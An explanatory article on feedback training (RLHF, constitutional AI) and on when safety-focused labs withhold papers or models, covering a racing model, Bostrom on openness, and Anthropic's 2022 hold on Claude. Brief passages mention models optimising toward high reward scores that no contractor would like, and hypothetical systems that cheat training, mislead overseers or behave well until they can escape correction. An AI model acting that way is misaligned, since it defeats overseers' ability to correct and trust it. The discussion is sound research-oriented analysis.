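# Holding back feedback-trained AI models: publication and release decisions at safety-focused labs

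## Feedback training, and what a lab can hold back

Feedback training is a way of improving language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People or another AI compare a model's answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Much of the early work came from researchers who feared that advanced AI might do great harm. Their employers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, have at times withheld models and products made this way, or papers about the work. One reason they have given is that publishing could speed up a race among AI developers before anyone knows how to make powerful systems safe. Nearly all accounts of these decisions come from the companies that made them, which also had commercial reasons to publish or keep quiet.

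### How feedback training works

A language model begins with pretraining. Developers run a vast quantity of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The pretrained model writes an answer by predicting one token after another. Pretraining doesn't reward it for doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with several more requests for stories. The researchers chose the prompt to show this behaviour, but the behaviour follows from the training, since one writing exercise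 often comes after another on a web page.

OpenAI researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Next came the comparisons. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. They fitted the numbers so that they would predict the contractors' choices by this rule:

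$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

In the last step the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Learning by trial and score in this way is called reinforcement learning, hence the usual name for the whole procedure: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No person needs to read the answers at this point, because the reward model stands in for the contractors. But the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and with enough optimisation a language model will hit on answers that score well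 and that no contractor would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$r(\text{answer}) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})}$$

Here *p*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, *p*<sub>old</sub> is the probability that the imitation model from the first step gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the imitation model would almost never have written needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because feedback training alone had made the model worse at several standard tests.

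The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI was testing its own product, mostly with prompts from people already trying out InstructGPT, and this favoured the new model. The result held when OpenAI repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had produced none of the training data. Still, the model had learned the preferences of a small paid group following OpenAI's written instructions, and the group's members agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The final training run took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

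Anthropic's form of feedback training, constitutional AI, replaces many of the human judges with an AI. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then told it to criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this several times, each time picking a principle at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

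Next, the researchers had the newly trained model produce two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model judged them by answering a multiple-choice question that included one of the principles. One version asked which answer was less harmful, and told the judge to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The judge's probabilities for the two options became the training data, 182,831 comparisons in all. Bai and colleagues combined these AI judgments of harmfulness with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

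Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, with little loss of helpfulness. This may be partly because Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer refusals that gave reasons over evasive ones, whereas the older human judgements had tended to favour evasion. The practical advantage is clearer, since a developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite a principle and run the process again without paying people for new labels.

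### Why researchers worried about risk developed it

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which behaviour they preferred. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the system learned to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a scoring rule by hand.

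That last point was the link to safety. A programmer who cannot state a goal exactly will write an approximation, and a capable system may satisfy it in ways that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI for this reason, since getting a complex goal slightly wrong "can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior". DeepMind (2017) listed three participants from each company in the joint project. Two of the three from OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, also co-wrote Anthropic's constitutional AI paper five years later.

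Feedback training also made language models pleasant enough to sell. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, and one of the lessons they listed from the project was that they had tried an alignment technique on systems in commercial use. They also found that feedback training improved performance on customers' tasks more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, at a small fraction of the cost.

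Feedback training does not add much raw ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. Feedback training mostly makes it easier for ordinary users to draw on abilities the model already gained in pretraining, and that ease of use is much of what customers pay for.

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether RLHF was really safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that it was, because Constitutional AI and other later techniques could not have existed without it, and because developers who see that alignment work makes models more valuable may invest more in that work. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells models trained with RLHF. The second argument also raises a problem, because anything that makes models more valuable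 gives investors a reason to pay for larger ones.

### Labs with a stated safety purpose

A safety-focused lab is one whose stated purpose includes reducing the dangers of advanced AI, whether or not its conduct matches that purpose.

Anthropic is the clearest case. It said a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

OpenAI counts as a safety-focused lab because of its 2018 Charter. In it, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It committed to the research needed to make AGI safe. It was also concerned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values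 and its concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it.

heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, published in April 2026, compared the company's newest statement of principles with the Charter and found that the focus had shifted towards economic and social questions. Fortune (2026) found in OpenAI's filings that its mission in 2016 and 2017 had included helping the world "build safe AI technology". It also quoted a critic who noted that neither the foundation nor the company now mentions safety explicitly in its mission. In *Our principles*, however, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company needs to make safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment. He expected periods when it would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further.

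Google DeepMind partly qualifies as a safety-focused lab. *Learning through human feedback*, its account of the 2017 project, describes a wider collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety, but DeepMind is the AI arm of Google, whose purposes are much broader.

OpenAI also sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models, Anthropic does the same with Claude, and Google builds its Gemini models into its own services. The labs regard these businesses as part of the plan. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers far behind the frontier cannot study them. It also acknowledged that safety research on large models must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the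 most careful researchers working on obsolete systems.

### What a lab can hold back

The harm Anthropic had in mind was acceleration, in which one lab's action makes more capable AI arrive sooner across the field or puts more pressure on rivals to ship early. The size of this effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had the lab decided otherwise. If a rival was going to make the same discovery a month later, publishing it brings the field forward by a month at most.

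A lab that wants to avoid acceleration can keep back any of several things:

- A result: Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable.
- A method: OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture or how it had trained the model, beyond an outline.
- Data or code: Bai and colleagues remarked that developers often keep their human preference labels private.
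- Weights: Altman recalled that OpenAI was nervous about releasing those of GPT-2, an early language model.
- A demonstration: Anthropic said that it tries to be thoughtful about showing off frontier abilities, even when it publishes nothing.
- A public product: Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research.
- The next training run: Anthropic announced in 2023 that it planned to commit itself to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards were met.

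A hold is the period in which a lab has a working model but chooses to keep it from the public. A lab can publish other material during a hold, or release a model while keeping information about it private. Bai and colleagues posted their principles and example prompts online without releasing the model, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it was made.

### Three motives

Labs hold things back for several reasons, which public accounts often conflate. One is fear of acceleration. Anthropic, for example, said it left research unpublished because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Another is fear that users will misuse a model or that the model will behave badly towards them. Altman gave a reason of this kind for OpenAI's hesitation over GPT-2, saying that the model's effects on society were uncertain. He now calls that worry misplaced, but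 credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive models to the public so that society and the lab learn from each. A third reason is commercial secrecy, since companies do not want rivals to copy what they have paid to find out.

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it left out technical details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. The competitive reason is ambiguous. OpenAI may have wanted to protect a lead or to avoid speeding up a race, and elsewhere in the report it discussed "acceleration risk" as a hazard in its own right. Five years earlier, when OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, it cited only safety and security. In 2023 it did commit to sharing further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

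Fear of acceleration and commercial secrecy are especially hard to tell apart as motives, because both lead a lab to keep the same information from the same people. An unpublished method therefore reveals little about why the lab kept it. Decisions about products are more informative. A company that only wants to guard its secrets has good reason to sell the product and hide the method, whereas one that fears acceleration also has to worry about the sale, since a successful launch can prompt rivals to act even if they learn nothing technical from it. Fear of misuse is a reason to test a product and restrict access to it, but less of a reason to hide a training method that only a handful of well-funded companies could use. This evidence is not conclusive, because a lab may also delay a product that is unfinished or too expensive to run, and outsiders cannot easily check what it later says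 about its motives.

### Timeline, June 2017 to March 2023

- June 2017: DeepMind and OpenAI publish their joint method for learning from human preferences.
- March 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper.
- Spring 2022: Anthropic trains the first version of Claude.
- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- December 2022: Anthropic publishes the constitutional AI paper.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and its technical report.

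## How a paper or a product speeds up other labs

Researchers at rival labs learn from a paper, while a product changes what customers ask for, where investors put their money and how long managers are prepared to wait. A lab that withholds only one of the two may prevent much less acceleration than it hopes.

### Six routes

The simplest thing a rival can learn is that an idea works. Much AI research leads nowhere, so once a paper, demonstration or product proves that an idea works, other labs can commit people and computers to it without debating whether to try. The 2017 backflip experiment provided that proof for human feedback. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted that an inventor can profit just from being the first to know that a technology has become feasible. To protect that knowledge, a lab has to keep the result secret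 as well as the method.

A published training recipe saves other labs more time than a product does. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training in enough detail that other labs did not have to work out by trial and error which parts mattered. Labs that are behind can use such details to catch up, though not immediately. Bostrom pointed out that copying an idea takes time and effort, and that firms do their own research partly to stay able to absorb other people's. Withholding the paper prevents most of this copying, but researchers who change jobs take what they know with them.

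Publishing a recipe also gives it to people who are less careful than its inventors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open*, a fictional Dr. Good works out the principles of advanced AI and decides not to build it until she has tested it properly. But she publishes her plans, and Dr. Amoral runs them on his own supercomputer. The piece concludes that open designs let the most careless person in the world set the pace of development. The argument applies only if Dr. Amoral can afford the supercomputer. Almost no one can afford to build a frontier language model, but a large company in a hurry could.

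Publishing data and code helps rivals more than publishing a method, because they can use the files directly. Collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, but another lab can train its own reward model on a published set of comparisons within days. Published tools also let newcomers who could never have built them do this work. A lab can prevent others from using its files by keeping them private, but the protection is limited, because rivals can pay contractors for their own judgements, use an AI judge as Anthropic did, or train on a public model's answers.

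A product can also speed up other labs through public demand, since few people read technical papers but anyone can try a chatbot. Customers then ask other companies for the same thing, investors back competitors, and those competitors can pay for larger training runs. A lab can block this route only by holding back the product and not demonstrating it publicly. Public attention may also slow the field down if it leads governments to regulate, so its overall effect on speed is less certain than its effect on spending.

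A launch also puts pressure on managers at other labs, who may shorten their testing or release a model they had meant to keep. They may do this before the new product has any customers, because they are reacting to the belief that a rival is ahead. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. The paper disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, partly because one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. Holding back the product relieves the pressure only while rivals don't know how good it is.

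The last way a release speeds up other labs is by helping the releasing lab advance the frontier, which gives its rivals a stronger model to match. Sales help to pay for the lab's next model, and users' requests reveal where the current one fails and can become training data, as OpenAI's customers' prompts did for InstructGPT. Holding the model back blocks this route completely, but the lab loses the sales and the user data.

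The table below shows which routes each kind of restraint blocks, if the lab otherwise behaves normally.

| Route | Withholding the paper | Withholding data and code | Holding the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it works | No, if a product or demonstration shows the result | No | Only if no paper reports the result |
| The recipe | Mostly, apart from what staff take with them | Partly, because rivals must rebuild the tools | No |
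| Reusable data and code | No, if the files are public | Yes, until rivals make their own | Partly, because rivals cannot collect the model's answers |
| Demand and investment | No | No | Yes, if there are no public demonstrations |
| Pressure to ship | No | No | Mostly, while rivals don't know how good the model is |
| Revenue and user data | No | No | Yes |

A company that sells its model but publishes no methods, data or code, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4, can still speed up other labs through at least four of the six routes.

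### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how much safety competing teams would give up in order to be first. In their model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

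$$\text{score} = c - s$$

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is large, capability counts for more compared with reduced safety, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

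Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and suppose that neither knows any capabilities, including its own. Both start with complete safety. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.5%, which adds about 0.005 to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases in which it wins, it now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The team gains nothing by lowering its safety level, so both teams stay completely safe.

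Now let each team know its own capability. The equilibrium safety level becomes

$$s = \frac{c}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1, which in this example is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. Weak teams gamble because they would probably lose otherwise. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the chance of disaster is one in three.

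The last case is the one in which everyone's capability is public. Suppose the leader has 1.5 and the runner-up has 1.2. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader stayed at 0.75, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.45, and a 45% chance of success beats the nothing it gets from losing. The leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile, which happens when

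$$s_{\text{leader}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where Δ is the gap between the two teams. Here that is 0.3, so the leader wins and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The same leader would have run a 25% risk if it had known only its own capability. A wide gap has the opposite effect: with capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the leader can afford complete safety.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster when μ = 2:

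| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Making every team's capability public is sometimes more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, but it can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little to who wins. Adding teams generally increases the danger. However, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins.

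The model fits several of the routes. Rivals learn how strong a lab is from a launch or a published test score, a recipe narrows the gap between leader and runner-up, and investment brings in more teams. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement and reduce their enmity.

The model treats the race as a single round, so its results concern how much teams skimp on safety and not how soon powerful AI arrives, which is the other half of acceleration. Nobody has measured *e* or μ, so the percentages only show which way the chances move. Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to the model's case of complete ignorance, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That case doesn't fit labs that test each new model and sell access to it, because they know far more.

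Another simplification, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is the assumption that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk themselves. A careful lab in that race can let a reckless rival fail, which it can't do when the disaster is shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even when the disaster is shared, players race however large it might be if moving first brings a large enough advantage. A lab that waits is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so the size of the disaster gives it little reason to wait.

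### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's 2017 article discusses similar questions without a formal model. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly, though he treated it as a matter of degree with several separate parts. He thought one lab sharing more of its basic research would probably speed up AI progress. He didn't think this mattered much in the long run, because a little more openness would change the speed only modestly.

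He worried more about a close race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place, possibly to someone who will skip the step. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

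However, openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, which was one of OpenAI's founding reasons for being open. It also lets outsiders check a lab's safety work. Bostrom suggested that outside checks could be especially useful because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He considered sharing goals and plans generally good, but thought sharing information about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps governments prepare but may also intensify the race. He judged sharing safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Feedback training makes that condition harder to meet, because a paper about it can help make models both safer and easier to sell.

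Bostrom also thought openness had fewer drawbacks early on, because ideas published long before the final stage of the race would have spread by then anyway. A lab could start open and close later, but rivals wouldn't believe its promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise is one of the main attractions of openness. He called his conclusions tentative, and they rest more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence from AI labs.

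### The case for releasing

An overhang is progress that already exists but that few people use. If labs hold back feedback training, or the products made with it, they may keep building larger pretrained models while the public keeps underestimating what those models can do. When someone eventually releases a usable one, a lot of progress becomes visible at once, and investment jumps further because it starts from a lower level. An early delay therefore leads to a faster period later, when time is more valuable because researchers can do their most useful safety work on models close to the dangerous level. They can watch a system cheat its training or mislead its overseers only in such models, and before then they have to guess how it might. The careful version of the argument is that the later rush cancels most, but not all, of the time gained.

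This depends on larger models arriving during the delay. Training them is expensive, and product sales are one way to pay for it. If nobody sells chatbots, labs have less money and less reason to build the next model, so less unused progress piles up. If a lab's rivals are only a few months behind, holding back its model can't create much of an overhang, because they will soon ship something similar, but it also gains only a few months of delay. The claim that later time is worth more is plausible for experiments. It is weaker for laws and institutions, which Bostrom listed among the things that improve when the world has longer to prepare, because they take years to build whether or not the models are impressive.

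Public use also reveals faults. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that planning in a vacuum is very hard because most expert predictions in a new field turn out wrong. It recommended deploying models, learning quickly and adjusting. Millions of users will try things that no test team would think of, and will find some problems that nobody knew to look for. The strongest form of the argument is that a lab which keeps its models private is doing safety work on a system that nobody is really using.

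Learning from use works only if faults show up while they are still small enough to repair, and the lab repairs them before it releases something stronger. Lessons from one model must also apply to the next. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A company can see and correct a chatbot's misleading answer, but a future system that behaves well until it can escape correction would give no such warning. Learning from use does not always require a full public launch. A lab can find many faults with a few thousand outside users, although it needs more to find rare faults and large social effects.

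OpenAI's 2023 statement also argued more broadly that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, feel its benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* put the case more simply, saying it is easier to prepare when change is gradual and there are real AIs to think about.

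By 2025 OpenAI had built this into a general view. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI arriving as a sudden jump, and so treated weak systems with outsized caution, as when it held back GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that the new view fits the company's commercial strategy, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

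The main difficulty is that releases may shorten the time between models. Suppose five successive models would have appeared a year apart if no lab had released them early. Releasing each one gives society a year to get used to it, but if the revenue and rivalry that follow cut the interval to six months, society has only half as long to adapt. Even a steady series of small steps can go too fast. OpenAI's 2023 statement said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead the company to change its deployment plans significantly. It didn't say how anyone would recognise that point. The 2025 statement grouped the likely failures of AI under misuse, misaligned systems and disruption to society, with no category for a race between labs, though it did allow for limiting a risky model to secure settings or trusted users.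 Since then, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* has called for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, so that safety work and society can keep up.

Competition can also push a lab to give up safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argued that OpenAI would face dramatic pressure to compromise on features that keep humans in control, because users and rivals would work to remove them. If he is right, a lab that finds a fault through public use and fixes it may not keep the fix.

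The remaining argument is that a lab far behind the frontier can neither study the most dangerous systems nor influence how others build them. Besides its point about near-human systems, Anthropic argued in its 2023 statement that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. It said that methods such as constitutional AI work only on large models, so researchers can't develop them on small ones, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need to have them to prove it. Anthropic also wanted an organisation that knew how to put new safety research into real systems quickly.

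These are strong reasons to build frontier models, but they don't show that a lab must release them. A lab could train a model, study it and keep it private. Labs usually release models because of money, since few backers will pay for ever larger training runs without a product to show for them. A safer lab's influence also depends on rivals copying its methods or governments listening to it, and a lab can publish safety methods without selling a chatbot. There is also a danger if every safety-focused group reasons this way and starts its own lab. In the example above, going from two teams to five raised the chance of disaster in every case. But Armstrong and colleagues gave all their teams the same motives, so their model doesn't include a lab that joins the race in order to be more careful. Such a lab helps more if it replaces a reckless competitor than if it only adds to the number of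 labs.

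## Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, studied it and kept it private. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company waited because it feared setting off an arms race among AI developers. Nearly all the testimony about this decision comes from Anthropic, which published its explanation in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how popular a chatbot could be.

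### What existed, and who could use it

In April 2022, Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round and described a team of around 40 people in a San Francisco office, according to Financial Express's *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). It planned to spend the money on infrastructure for studying increasingly powerful models.

In April 2022, Anthropic researchers published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes how they used RLHF to build a conversational assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers retrained their models on the new choices roughly once a week and gave the crowdworkers the updated versions. The paper predates ChatGPT, so hindsight about ChatGPT can't have shaped it. It shows that Anthropic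 had a working assistant by the spring of 2022, which rivals could read about. It doesn't show that this assistant was the model Anthropic later sold as Claude, or that it was good enough to sell.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had prioritized safety research over public deployment. The company's safety work included two kinds of research that don't require customers: automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, and interpretability, the attempt to understand how a network works internally.

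According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, a feature for the Indian magazine Open, Anthropic had about 50 people and a working chatbot by the summer of 2022, and employees were debating on Slack whether to release it. Some wanted to wait because they feared that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots and might spend little time testing later models. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back. Singh doesn't name the employees or set out the case for releasing Claude, so it is hard to tell how close the decision was.

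Outsiders got access in stages. In January 2023, TechCrunch reported in *Anthropic's Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations* that selected testers could use Claude inside Slack and had begun describing their conversations on Twitter. By March, according to Singh, a handful of partners had been testing Claude for months, including the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Some of them may have had access before ChatGPT appeared, but a private trial would have put much less pressure on rivals than a public chatbot because few people would have known about it.

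### How long the hold lasted

Anthropic wrote that it trained the model in the spring, while Singh describes a working chatbot in the summer. Both dates can be right, since a company may train a model in April, spend some weeks improving and testing it, and debate its release in July. But the length of the hold differs considerably depending on which date is used as its start. The table below counts spring as March to May and summer as June to August.

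| Starting point | Time until ChatGPT | Time until Claude opened to customers |
|---|---|---|
| First version trained, spring 2022 | 6 to 9 months | 9½ to 12½ months |
| Working chatbot under debate, summer 2022 | 3 to 6 months | 6½ to 9½ months |

The period before ChatGPT's release on 30 November matters most for the question of acceleration. Until then, Anthropic could believe that launching Claude would set off a race. ChatGPT set it off instead, and as Singh points out, keeping Claude private after that could do little to slow OpenAI down.

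This makes the last 104 days harder to explain. If Anthropic had a finished product and was waiting only for someone else to go first, it could have launched in December. The company may have spent the winter making a research model reliable enough for customers, or it may have remained cautious for other reasons. Fear of starting a race explains at most the delay up to 30 November.

### How the explanation changed

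Anthropic mentioned the decision in two sentences of its 8 March 2023 statement, in the paragraph that gave its rule on publishing. It then said that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had become smaller. It didn't say what the delay had cost. Elsewhere in the statement, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might trigger competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems, but it didn't connect this warning to the decision about Claude.

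In 2024 a Time reporter asked Amodei about Anthropic's decision in the summer of 2022 to keep Claude private. Singh quotes him as replying, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." By then he knew how much OpenAI had gained by releasing first, and that the race his colleagues had feared had begun anyway.

Amodei was more definite in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. NDTV quotes him as saying that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT and chose not to release it "because we were worried that it would kick off an arms race". He feared that a race would leave too little time to build the systems safely. After someone else released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the arms race had begun and that it could release its own. He thought the delay had probably given the world a few more months, an estimate that depends on what other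 labs would have done.

Anthropic in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 both said that the company had the model early and held it back on purpose, but they gave different reasons for ending the hold. Anthropic cited the size of the gap between Claude and the best public models. Amodei's reason was another company's launch, after which there was no longer a race to prevent.

The difference matters for later models. If Anthropic trained a model well ahead of anything the public can use, a company that releases only when the gap is small would hold it back, but one that was only trying not to start a race would have no such reason, because the race is already under way. Amodei called the 2022 situation a "one-time overhang", which fits the second view, since no lab could hide the unused progress again once ChatGPT had made it visible. There is a separate dispute over whether Anthropic ever promised to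 stay behind the public frontier.

Anthropic had reasons to tell the story both times. In March 2023 it was about to launch a chatbot more than three months after OpenAI, and saying that it had built one first made the company look careful instead of slow. In February 2026 Amodei offered the delay as one of several examples of Anthropic acting against its commercial interest, along with positions on chip policy that angered its suppliers and disagreements with the US administration. That month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Financial Express, and a reputation for restraint helps a company that markets itself as trustworthy. Amodei also told Kamath that the decision was "well documented". Many people have repeated the story, but their accounts come largely from Anthropic. The Slack messages from the summer of 2022 would be better evidence than later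 interviews.

### Other reasons to wait

A company can keep a model private for ordinary reasons, and its staff can later remember the most honourable one. Three ordinary reasons could plausibly explain Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private in 2022, and each would have left somewhat different evidence.

Claude may simply not have been ready. Anthropic called the spring model the "first version", which implies that it kept working on it. A team of 40 or 50 people, most of whom had joined to do research, would have needed time to build a service with accounts, billing and checks for abuse. The months of testing with partners and the 104 days between the releases of ChatGPT and Claude also suggest that work remained. But a chatbot doesn't have to be polished before the public can try it, and Singh describes Anthropic's as working by the summer. Unreadiness therefore explains the delay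 in the winter better than the delay in the summer, when, on Singh's account, staff were already arguing about the consequences of success.

Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve the public, since a free chatbot with millions of users needs a great deal of computing time. It had raised its money in 2022 to study models. Amazon committed up to $4 billion only in September 2023, and its cloud business then supplied much of the infrastructure as Anthropic grew. But a chip shortage limits the size of a launch more than it prevents one. Anthropic opened Claude to paying customers in March 2023, before the Amazon deal and a further $450 million round in May. It could have tried something similar the previous autumn, with a waiting list or a limit on the number of users.

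The collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, may have made the shortage feel worse. Bankman-Fried had led the $580 million round, and Singh notes that FTX went bankrupt nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's managers had reason to be careful with money that winter, but the bankruptcy can't explain the choice they had made in the summer, when Bankman-Fried was still rich.

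Unfinished safety testing is the hardest explanation to separate from the official one, because Anthropic said it wanted Claude for safety research. That could mean testing whether Claude itself would harm its users, in which case the company should release it once the tests come out well. It could also mean using Claude to learn how to make later, more powerful systems safe before competition leaves no time for it. Amodei's remark to Kamath about needing time to build these systems safely is closer to the second aim.

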